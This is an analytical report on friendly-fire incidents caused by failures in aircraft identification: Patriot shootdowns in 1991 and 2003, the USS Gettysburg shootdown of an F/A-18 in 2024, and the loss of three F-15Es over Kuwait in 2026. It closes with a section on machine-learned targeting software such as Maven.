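Patriot crews spent nearly all their time watching friendly aircraft. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1, although these figures give about 4,600 to 1. When enemy targets are this rare, even a classifier that is almost always right can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

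The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery could have observed every sortie, they would have had nearly 2.5 million chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft. The real number was lower because no battery could see the whole theatre, but the Board also put the possible observations in the millions.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. The system shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but two of its eleven engagements of supposed missiles, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts friendly fire in 25 per cent of twelve engagements, a figure that includes the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery.

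The share of engagements that were friendly fire is more useful for deciding how to respond when the system reports a missile, while the number of sorties per shootdown is a better measure of the danger to pilots. Both figures are imprecise, because one more or one fewer shootdown would change them greatly.

Patriot did well at its main task, missile defense. The Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles it engaged caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The Army and Patriot's designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be fatal. The Board found that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures were poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft.

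The Board also found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly". The problem had already shown up in training exercises, and the Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

### Was automation the cause?

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation, and the speed of automated action, was "likely sufficient on its own" to cause the loss of the Tornado. This argument is strong up to a point, because software assigned the label, and the crew had only a minute to question it and had been trained to trust it.

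But the British inquiry's findings contradict the claim that the automated rule was enough to cause the attack. A working Mode 4 transponder would have prevented the classification, so the rule could not have led to an attack without a second fault. Brookings accepts that other systems might have prevented the tragedy if they had worked. Automatic classification misled the crew, but the inquiry says they decided to engage and then launched the missile themselves.

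Automatic firing played a clearer part in the F/A-18 case. In automatic mode, returning the launchers to ready status was enough to fire, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator would also have had to authorise the engagement. It is uncertain whether that would have saved White, because the operators at three sites were already convinced that they were looking at a missile, and one of them might well have approved the launch. The extra seconds would have helped only if the false track had disappeared or someone had received evidence that didn't come from the same radars.

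The alternative explanation puts more weight on training, doctrine and missing equipment. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army gave its Patriot operators less training and put less experienced crews in charge. Training rewarded "rote drills", and crews could qualify without learning when the software was likely to be wrong. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, so he has some interest in an explanation that proves him right. Still, the British inquiry separately criticised the crew's training and the doctrine of firing early.

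Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. He points instead to how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software. They settled the requirements first and tested the system with operators near the end, when major changes were expensive. Operational tests had revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not include it in operator training. Their failure to act on a known fault is good evidence for Ding's argument.

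He treats ghost tracks differently, as a relatively unpredictable interaction that developers would have struggled to discover. Crews, however, met similar faults in the field. The television journalist Robert Riggs, who accompanied Patriot forces during the 2003 invasion, asked in *Blue On Blue* (2004) whether chronic problems with the upgraded system had contributed to White's death. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes his description of screens that showed incoming ballistic missiles where there were friendly aircraft or nothing at all. Once, a Raytheon technician ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

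The two readings overlap, because people chose the broad criteria and the Army chose to rely on automatic mode after its original guidance had advised against it. A better explanation is that the software supplied a false label in each shootdown, while doctrine, training and gaps in equipment removed the checks that might have corrected it. According to the British findings, the missing IFF reply and the battery's isolation played a large part in the Tornado's loss. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the sites were in communication, and a larger part was played by the false track and a firing mode that the tactical director did not fully understand or remember.

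### What changed afterwards

The first change, a standby order issued after the Tornado shootdown, failed within eleven days, when a Patriot shot down an F/A-18. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can hit before permission is given. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

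The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over firing, repairs to Mode 4, better sharing of the air picture, and protected corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, which might have revealed the Tornado's fault before it reached Iraq. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

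The Army added checks before a Patriot battery could fire. It also began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators that the system can be wrong and how to question its labels. Hawley regarded the new attitude as the most important change, but he found that training was not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes continued in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

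According to Hawley, the Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot as of 2017. Batteries may operate under different rules today, because commanders set rules of engagement for each operation. US policy also required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says that nobody had clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

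Manual engagement of aircraft, in which an operator has to approve each shot, would not on its own have protected either jet in 2003. It applies only to tracks that the software labels as aircraft, and Patriot had labelled both jets as missiles. For manual engagement to work as a safeguard, an operator has to be able to question the label before the system decides which firing procedure applies.

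## Failed identification links: USS Gettysburg in 2024

Operators are unlikely to question a label they have no reason to doubt. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18F fighters preparing to land on the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser's systems for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the crew on watch believed they were working.

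The US Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, together with reports on three other mishaps from the same deployment. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough when a colleague was making a mistake. It omits the equipment faults, which are known from journalists who quoted the investigation report, although Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes that report as the most heavily censored of the four.

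Press accounts differ on the report's length and the time of the shots. Air Force Times says the report is 152 pages long, while RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* (2025) says 600, which may cover all four reports. Air Force Times puts the shots at 11.25 to 11.26 p.m. Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time, which was about 2.25 a.m. in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the first missile approached the jet shortly before 2 a.m. The times below are in Zulu and follow Air Force Times, which gives the most detailed sequence.

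### The night of 21 December

The *Truman* and its escorts had been in the Red Sea for about a week, fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The *Gettysburg*, which directed the group's air defence, had joined it there only three days earlier. According to The War Zone, the cruiser's crew took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen, launched that evening.

Air Force Times reports that the carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing that the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved and that did not reach every unit. The strike aircraft took off around 5 p.m. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis hit back with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the group expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called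 his superiors to express concern.

As the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have meant that anything still flying towards the carrier was not friendly. Two F/A-18Fs were still in the air. The cruiser's crew first labelled them unknown, then misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

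The jet that the cruiser shot down was probably a tanker. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* describes both jets as returning from airstrikes, but The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that a Navy aviation command told reporters the lost aircraft had been on a refuelling mission. It had refuelled the second jet shortly before. Tankers often land late because other aircraft may still need their fuel, so a crew that assumes everyone is back can easily miss one.

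The tanker's crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and thought it was chasing a Houthi drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. About a minute later the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming, switched on their afterburners and considered ejecting. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

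At 11.25 p.m. a legal officer on the strike group's staff saw friendly "blue tracks" where the picture had previously shown an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer who could have intervened for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but the launches were only about a minute apart, so the order would have had to come almost immediately. For most of the five minutes, only the third jet was still at risk.

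### What the Cooperative Engagement Capability does

One of the reported faults involved the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements. Each user's computer combines these measurements into the same track, whereas Link 16 users mainly exchange finished tracks. The combined track is accurate enough for one ship to guide a missile using another's radar. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) traces CEC to a research programme that began in 1977 at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

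CEC aligns the sensors' coordinates to keep misaligned radars from splitting one aircraft into two tracks. *From NTDS to JADC2* (2026), a blog article, calls this process "precision gridlock" and warns that jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation could bring back errors in the positions of aircraft that contribute data.

CEC mainly improves the accuracy of a track's position rather than its identification, so a fault in the connection between IFF and CEC can leave a friendly aircraft accurately tracked but unidentified. The two systems can be closely linked. In August 2014, for example, the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, worked with the Navy to test a shipboard IFF interrogator that CEC controls.

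### From fault to missing label

Several people on watch told investigators that the cruiser's IFF often failed, in four ways. The War Zone quotes the list without the effect of each failure on a track, so the table gives the likely effects, based on how such equipment normally works. It also includes the problems with two radars and with PPLI, the jet's own report over Link 16.

| Reported fault | Likely effect on a friendly jet's track |
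|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | The screen shows an old reply at a place the jet has already left |
| Mode 5 video not displayed | The jet answers, but the operator sees no encrypted reply |
| IFF not correlating with CEC | The reply reaches the ship, but the CEC track gets no friendly label from it |
| IFF spiral tracks | False tracks curve across the screen and make real replies harder to find |
| PPLI problem on Link 16 | The jet's own report does not mark its track as friendly |
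| Reduced coverage by the ship's SPY-1 radar | The ship can lose the track and later start a new one without the old label |
| Radar trouble on the E-2D, a radar aircraft | Other units lose a second view that could have kept the track going |

The faults have different remedies. With stale video, the old reply may appear to belong to another aircraft or to none, but an operator can discover the error by checking the time of the reply. If Mode 5 video is missing, the operator has no reply on the screen to check.

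The spiral tracks are the hardest to interpret. One possible cause is that a nearby aircraft's transponder answers signals that leak from the side of the interrogator's antenna. The equipment then plots the aircraft in the direction of the antenna's main beam. As the beam sweeps and the aircraft comes closer, these false positions can trace a spiral. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this happened on the *Gettysburg*.

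The crew had deliberately reduced radar coverage while the cruiser's helicopter was landing, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a cruiser shuts down a large part of its radar during a landing to protect the helicopter. He writes that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the landing. After the landing, the radar detected the jet again and an operator identified it as a "Vampire", an incoming missile.

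If Eyer is right, the crew had good evidence that the aircraft was friendly but lost that evidence along with the old track. The gap in coverage would also have made the jet look more threatening, because an object that first appears close to the ship and is heading for the carrier resembles a low-flying missile that has just come over the horizon.

### The software explanation

Eyer published his account by February 2025, about ten months before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. He argues that the ship's command-and-decision software, which connects IFF to the rest of the Aegis combat system, had faults the Navy had not disclosed to the crew. He says PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators often got stuck in the software.

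In Eyer's account, an electronic-warfare operator on the *Gettysburg* recognised the jet from its radar emissions. The operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. Eyer says the Navy's engineering command had known about this fault since 2021. The report would have been especially valuable because it did not depend on the jet's transponder or Link 16. If Eyer is right, the operator had correctly identified the jet while the captain's picture still showed a missile.

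The later investigation supports this account's claims about the IFF failures, a PPLI problem, the reduced radar coverage and the failure to report faults properly. Navy officials have also acknowledged a software fault in the connections to IFF. But press accounts of the investigation do not confirm that the three kinds of message got stuck, or that an operator had received a valid reply from the jet.

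Eyer also claims that CEC was not working that night, that the crew knew this and had not reported it, and that a working CEC would have made the shootdown impossible. The evidence for a complete failure is mixed. The fault "IFF not correlating with CEC" suggests that CEC was running at least some of the time during the deployment. But the investigators' verdict, as The War Zone quotes it, lists "CDEC" among the deficient systems, which may be a misprint for CEC. Eyer's last claim is too strong, because if IFF replies were not reaching CEC tracks, a working CEC could have tracked the jet accurately and still shown it as unidentified.

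His account gives two possible reasons for the missing PPLI. Reports after the event said the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but its messages could also have reached the ship and got stuck there. In either case, the cruiser's operators would have seen a track with no report from the aircraft itself.

The three-hour loss of Link 16 cannot by itself account for a missing label at 11.25 p.m. The network had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, if Air Force Times gives all its times on the same clock. The outage may have kept the crew from following the change in aircraft tasking. The network's return may also have given them false confidence, because a restored connection does not mean that every type of message is getting through.

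### A picture that hid its own faults

When a track shows no friendly reply, either the aircraft did not answer or the ship failed to receive, match or display the answer. The crew needed to know which, but according to The War Zone, those on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF system was not working.

Business Insider, which saw the investigation before its release, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system. The problems affected identification, track reporting and the coordination of weapons, among other functions. The crew did not report the IFF faults properly up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about them. Because the faults came and went, a sailor could know that IFF often failed without knowing that it was failing at a given moment. The investigators wrote of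 an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile, a missile never gives a valid reply, and 2 per cent of friendly jets fail to answer a working interrogator. If the ship's own IFF is out of action for a share q of the time, then:

P(enemy | no reply) = 1 ÷ (1 + q + (1 − q) × 0.02)

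If IFF always works (q = 0), a missing reply raises the probability that the contact is an enemy from 50 to 98 per cent. If IFF is down 30 per cent of the time (q = 0.3), a missing reply raises it only to 76 per cent. If IFF is certainly down (q = 1), the probability stays at 50 per cent because a missing reply carries no information. A crew who wrongly believe that IFF is working therefore act on a probability of 98 per cent when the evidence supports only 50.

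The B-1B crew over Zabul made a similar mistake with their targeting pod. The pod could never show a strobe, so a test on the ground would have exposed the problem. An intermittent IFF fault is harder to guard against because the set can pass a test and fail an hour later.

Software could test a ship's IFF continuously by checking whether friendly aircraft known to be nearby are replying, and warn the crew when too few are. When a carrier is recovering its jets, its crew know from radio calls and the landing schedule that several are nearby. If each has a 2 per cent chance of not answering and their faults are unrelated, three will all fail to answer only eight times in a million, so three missing replies would point strongly to a fault on the ship. But the test works only if the crew know that the aircraft are there, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew thought they had all landed. To them, three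 unidentified tracks heading for the carrier could equally well have been three missiles.

The fear of missiles was also reasonable, because enemy weapons were far more common here than they had been for the Patriot crews of 2003. An official told The War Zone that the *Truman* group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. Eyer writes that in these conditions the defending ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under this rule, a ship whose IFF fails can treat all its own aircraft as targets.

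The last technical check depended on the same equipment as the friendly label. Eyer says the combat system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. This protects a friendly jet only if its reply reaches the part of the system that controls the missile. A fault that loses the reply can therefore remove both the friendly label and the block on firing.

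### Friendly tracks on another screen

The legal officer's "blue tracks" show that the strike group's staff and the cruiser had different pictures of the same jets by 11.25 p.m. at the latest. This makes it less likely that the aircraft had simply failed to identify themselves, because the staff's friendly label must have had a source. The difference fits better with a fault in how the cruiser received or processed the information.

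It is less clear when the staff's picture became correct. Air Force Times describes blue tracks on an object that had "previously" been identified as a missile, which suggests that the label changed. If it changed as the first missile left the launcher, the staff had almost no time to help the tanker. Eyer believes that people on the carrier had known all along that the jet was friendly. He writes that one of them said so on the air-defence radio circuit, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

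The investigators' judgement is closer to his. In a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, they found that people on watch across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. But no single person had all of that information, which included the aircraft's radio calls, the carrier's knowledge of who had landed, the friendly tracks on another screen and the cruiser's history of IFF faults. People had to talk to each other to bring it together, and several of the failures that night were in communication.

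### Who was responsible

The investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges. They found his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him and, as quoted by The War Zone, "neither responsible nor prudent". Task & Purpose and Breaking Defense quote "reasonable" instead of "responsible". The investigators held that he could have understood and compensated for both the faulty equipment and the weaknesses of his watch team.

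This is a demanding standard, because the people on watch had not told the captain that IFF was down at that moment. But the faults had been frequent for weeks, and a captain who knows this can ask for a voice check with the carrier before firing on an unidentified track. The published accounts do not include how long the cruiser had been tracking the jets as missiles, so it is difficult to judge whether there was time for a voice check.

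The investigators also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained Hodges, and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Breaking Defense reports that they criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. The Navy replaced Hodges a little more than a month after the shootdown. Eyer says it did not relieve him "for cause", and fears that blaming a single captain lets wider problems go uncorrected. The Navy has not said what action it took against anyone else.

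Limited joint training made all of this more likely. The *Gettysburg* operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and that a strike group official would have liked a group exercise "longer than two days". Besides limiting teamwork, operating alone gives a crew few chances to discover that their ship's picture lacks friendly aircraft that other ships can see.

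### Repairs to the software and the training

On the day the report came out, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF interoperability fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board", according to The War Zone. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, so the fault may have put friendly aircraft at risk well beyond one strike group.

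The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

The Navy's spending and the number of initiatives show that it took the faults seriously, but don't measure how well the repairs work. In December 2025 the official described the software work as still in progress. Correcting the known IFF fault should keep more friendly labels on the screen, but it would not necessarily warn a crew if a different fault removed them. The officials' published remarks do not mention such a warning.

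## Allied forces on separate networks: Kuwait in 2026

Although the *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* belonged to the same navy, the picture on the cruiser differed from the one the strike group's staff saw. Allies' pictures differ more from the outset because each country buys its own radars, radios and display software and decides what to tell the others. A coalition therefore usually has several overlapping national pictures.

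### Why allied displays disagree

One air force may report positions over Link 16 while its neighbour relies on an older data link or voice radio. Two countries that both use Link 16 may have different versions of the message standard. In the 2013 trial off the US East Coast, such differences prevented some command systems from passing on Mode 5 identities.

Link 16 and the encrypted IFF modes work only between units that hold the same keys, and the keys change regularly. If a country receives a new key late, its interrogators get no valid reply from friendly aircraft, even when the aircraft's equipment is working. Units can also lack unencrypted codes. The American battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had no Mode 1 codes.

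Governments also withhold some tracks on purpose. An enemy could use the position of a stealth aircraft or a special forces team, and sharing it with more countries makes a leak more likely. Software between two national networks may therefore remove the track, or pass on the position without identifying whose unit it is. This helps hide the unit from the enemy but makes an ally more likely to attack it.

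Even when both governments want to share a track, a gateway has to convert it to the other network's format, and the gateway drops any information that format has no field for. Suppose one country's software distinguishes "friend" from "assumed friend" and the other's has only "friend" and "unknown". Someone has to decide in advance how the gateway will translate "assumed friend", and a cautious engineer may choose "unknown".

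Air forces usually share flight plans separately from tracks. They issue a daily schedule of missions, times and transponder codes, and an ally may get an edited copy over another network or from a liaison officer. If a jet changes its route after take-off, anyone who isn't told will be using an outdated schedule.

An invented example shows how these gaps can affect one jet as it flies home through an ally's airspace:

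| Evidence | Display of the jet's own country | Display of the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Position and speed | The same position and speed |
| Encrypted IFF | Valid reply | No valid reply, because the new key has not arrived |
| Position report over the data link | Received, with identity | Not received, because the ally is on another network |
| Flight schedule | Includes the new route | Lists only the old route |
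| Label | Friendly | Unknown |

Both radars work, and neither operator has made a mistake. The ally's operator could settle the question by phone if there is time and someone answers.

The three sources of identity can also fail together. If one liaison office delivers the keys, the network settings and the schedule, the ally cannot identify any of its partner's aircraft on a day when the office delivers nothing.

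### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which the US called Operation Epic Fury. Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at countries across the Gulf, including Kuwait. US forces operate from three main air bases in Kuwait, according to the defence publisher Janes. One is Ali Al Salem, where the Tornado had been heading in 2003.

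On the third day of the war, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, gave the time as 11.03 p.m. Eastern Time on 1 March. This was 7.03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, so accounts use both dates. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected, and rescuers recovered them in stable condition. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

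Many people took "air defenses" to mean a ground-based missile battery, and it was rumoured to be a Patriot, which Kuwait operates. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported a different cause. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays the report, which cites unnamed US officials. They said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American aircraft soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

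Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gives a similar account from people familiar with the incident, who said fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. The two reports may rely on some of the same officials, so they may not be independent. Both are consistent with CENTCOM's statement, because fighters on patrol are part of a country's air defences.

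The physical evidence also suggests that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. Footage appears to show one spiralling down with smoke and fire at its tail and both tail fins gone. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew suggested shots from behind, probably with a heat-seeking missile that has a fairly small warhead. The Patriot missiles that hit the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 killed everyone aboard. But survival doesn't rule out a larger missile. The crew that the *Gettysburg* shot down survived by ejecting before the missile reached them.

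A second video appeared on 6 March. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes it as showing an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together in a clear sky. According to the article, the footage is probably genuine but unconfirmed. If genuine, it is strong evidence that a fighter attacked at least one of the jets at short range. Such an attack would also help explain why the American crews apparently did not evade, because a heat-seeking missile needs no radar signal that could warn its target.

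The evidence that a Kuwaiti fighter fired is therefore good, but no official has confirmed it on the record. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said only that the losses were "not from hostile enemy fire". CENTCOM declined to discuss the reports during the investigation. The Kuwaiti defence ministry said that its forces had confronted hostile aerial targets around dawn and that "joint technical measures were taken" afterwards. It did not explain what those measures were.

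No findings appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause. The only other F-15E it lists as destroyed in the campaign was lost over Iran, so friendly fire accounts for three of the four.

### What the pilot may have believed

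About 21 hours before the friendly fire, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to the Associated Press account *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026), the US Army's report on the attack found that radar had not detected the drone. The port's loudspeaker had announced an all-clear some 20 minutes before it hit. Kuwait's forces had good reason to fear that more drones would get through, which could explain why armed Kuwaiti fighters were in the air and why their crews were nervous. But a drone alert doesn't explain why a pilot would fire at three large twin-engined jets.

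The former fighter pilot said the normal procedure is to query an aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft by sight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Even if it was off, the former pilot said, the lack of a reply did not justify attacking aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

A former F/A-18 pilot who spoke to The War Zone was just as puzzled. His only procedural explanation, which he thought bordered on implausible, was that a ground controller had wrongly directed the attacking pilot to the F-15Es and that the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see". He accepted that a pilot might launch one missile by accident, but not three.

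The War Zone thinks it highly improbable that the pilot mistook the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s, which also have twin tail fins, because the pilot would have had to make the same mistake three times at close range. But Iranian aircraft were a real threat that week, when a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack the Al Udeid air base.

The three shots need not have been separate mistakes, which weakens that argument. A pilot who had decided that the formation was Iranian, or heard it from a controller, would have had the same reason to fire each time. Each approach did give him another chance to identify the aircraft. But the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, which The War Zone also mentions, shows how much pilots can miss when they expect to see an enemy.

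The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) says that the footage, if genuine, would suggest that the Kuwaiti pilot "deliberately shot down" the F-15E. This could mean that he fired on purpose because he believed the target was hostile, as pilots in friendly-fire cases often do, or that he knowingly attacked an ally. Some commentators raised the second possibility, but no official has suggested it, and a video of the attack cannot show what he believed.

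If a controller directed the pilot to the F-15Es because a Kuwaiti display showed them as unknown or hostile, the case belongs with the other failures of identity data. If the pilot misjudged them by eye, the shared picture might have been correct, and he might have ignored it or never received it. Nobody has published the label on the Kuwaiti display, the pilot's orders or the result of any IFF query, so there is no basis yet for blaming IFF, Link 16 or any other part of the network.

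### The claim that AI was involved

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected it to the debate over autonomous weapons. The immediate prompt was a dispute between Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, and the AI company Anthropic over weapons that could kill without human input.

The commentary treats a Patriot as the more likely culprit, although it mentions the Wall Street Journal's report. It asks why software built to recognise friendly aircraft would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile. It also asks whether all three jets failed to answer IFF, or whether the crew or software on the ground failed to recognise their replies. These questions are reasonable if a Patriot was responsible, but they matter much less if a pilot fired at close range.

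New Lines Magazine offers no evidence that a machine-learned system was involved, and it concedes that the public may never learn whether software, human error or both were to blame. It argues by analogy that complicated weapons fail in ways their owners do not expect, and that AI will make them more complicated. The Kuwait case doesn't support this argument, though it may be true. The older Patriot shootdowns would have been better examples, since investigators documented how software supplied a false label.

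Nobody has produced evidence that AI contributed at an earlier stage either, although it could have, for example through software that sorted radar tracks for a Kuwaiti controller.

### The Ukrainian F-16, August 2024

An earlier loss led to a similar argument before anyone had published a cause. On 26 August 2024, about three weeks after Ukraine presented its first F-16s, one of them crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksiy Mes. Ukraine's General Staff announced the loss three days later. It said the F-16s had shot down four cruise missiles and that contact with one jet was lost as the jet approached its next target.

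Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, then claimed that a Patriot battery had shot the aircraft down because units had failed to coordinate. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of discrediting the service. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk on 30 August but did not give the crash as the reason.

Officials confirmed the crash, the pilot's death and the mission he was flying, but they appear never to have confirmed Bezuhla's account. Her claim is plausible, because a fighter chasing a cruise missile flies close to an object that a battery may also be trying to hit, and Ukraine was fitting Western jets and missiles into a command system that dated partly from Soviet times. But these circumstances do not show what, if anything, hit the aircraft, and press reports at the time also raised pilot error and mechanical failure. The crash is therefore best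 left out of any count of Patriot's friendly-fire cases.

### What coalitions do to share identities

NATO's main remedy is common standards. Mode 5 and Link 16 both have NATO specifications, so equipment from different countries should be able to exchange replies and tracks. For ground units, the alliance has a shared message format called NATO Friendly Force Information, which national tracking systems used to exchange positions in Afghanistan. A common format reduces translation errors, but it doesn't help when a cryptographic key is missing or a government withholds a track.

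Coalitions also put officers from several countries in the same operations centre, so a liaison officer can ask his own side about an unidentified track without waiting for the networks to exchange data. This works best when the track is minutes away. It is little help to a pilot who is already behind the other aircraft, unless someone has already given him the answer.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the United States had built links with its Gulf partners before the war, including regional air-defence networks, and the campaign relied on "regionally integrated air defense networks" to protect its forces. Networks can be integrated well enough to warn everyone of a ballistic missile without identifying every allied jet to each fighter pilot.

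The Inspector General also reports that CENTCOM dispersed its forces, often to new bases, to make them less vulnerable. Dispersal was sensible protection against missiles, but it presumably made American flight patterns less familiar to the partners watching them. More than 200 fighters took part in the campaign's first days, so there were many aircraft to track.

Exercises can reveal gaps between allies before a war starts. In January 2026, less than seven weeks before the F-15Es went down, CENTCOM announced that the exercise Blue Sands 26.1 had strengthened integrated air defence and defences against drones across its air forces. Such an announcement does not measure how often one country's display shows another's aircraft correctly.

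The 2013 trial is old but gives better evidence, because the Pentagon's test office published the faults as well as the successes. The testers found the mismatched Link 16 standards only because they followed an identity from the first interrogator to the other systems that needed it, rather than stopping at the first valid reply.

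## What machine learning adds to the risk

A track's identity can be wrong at its source even if every network transmits it correctly. In older systems, the source was usually an IFF reply, an engineer's rule or a person. In newer systems, it is often a machine-learned model, and networks pass on its output just as readily. No published investigation appears to have traced a friendly-fire attack to such a model, so the evidence for the added risk comes from descriptions of deployed systems, experiments on comparable models and calculations.

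### Where armed forces use learned models

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and live drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. A user can select a box to see which aircraft or launchers could strike that target, and compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks these options, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

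Maven also has its own common operating picture. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the Army's aviation planning software has fed into it since June 2025. By 2023, Maven could generate fire missions through the Army's artillery command software. A wrong label on drone footage can therefore reach a gun crew without anyone retyping it.

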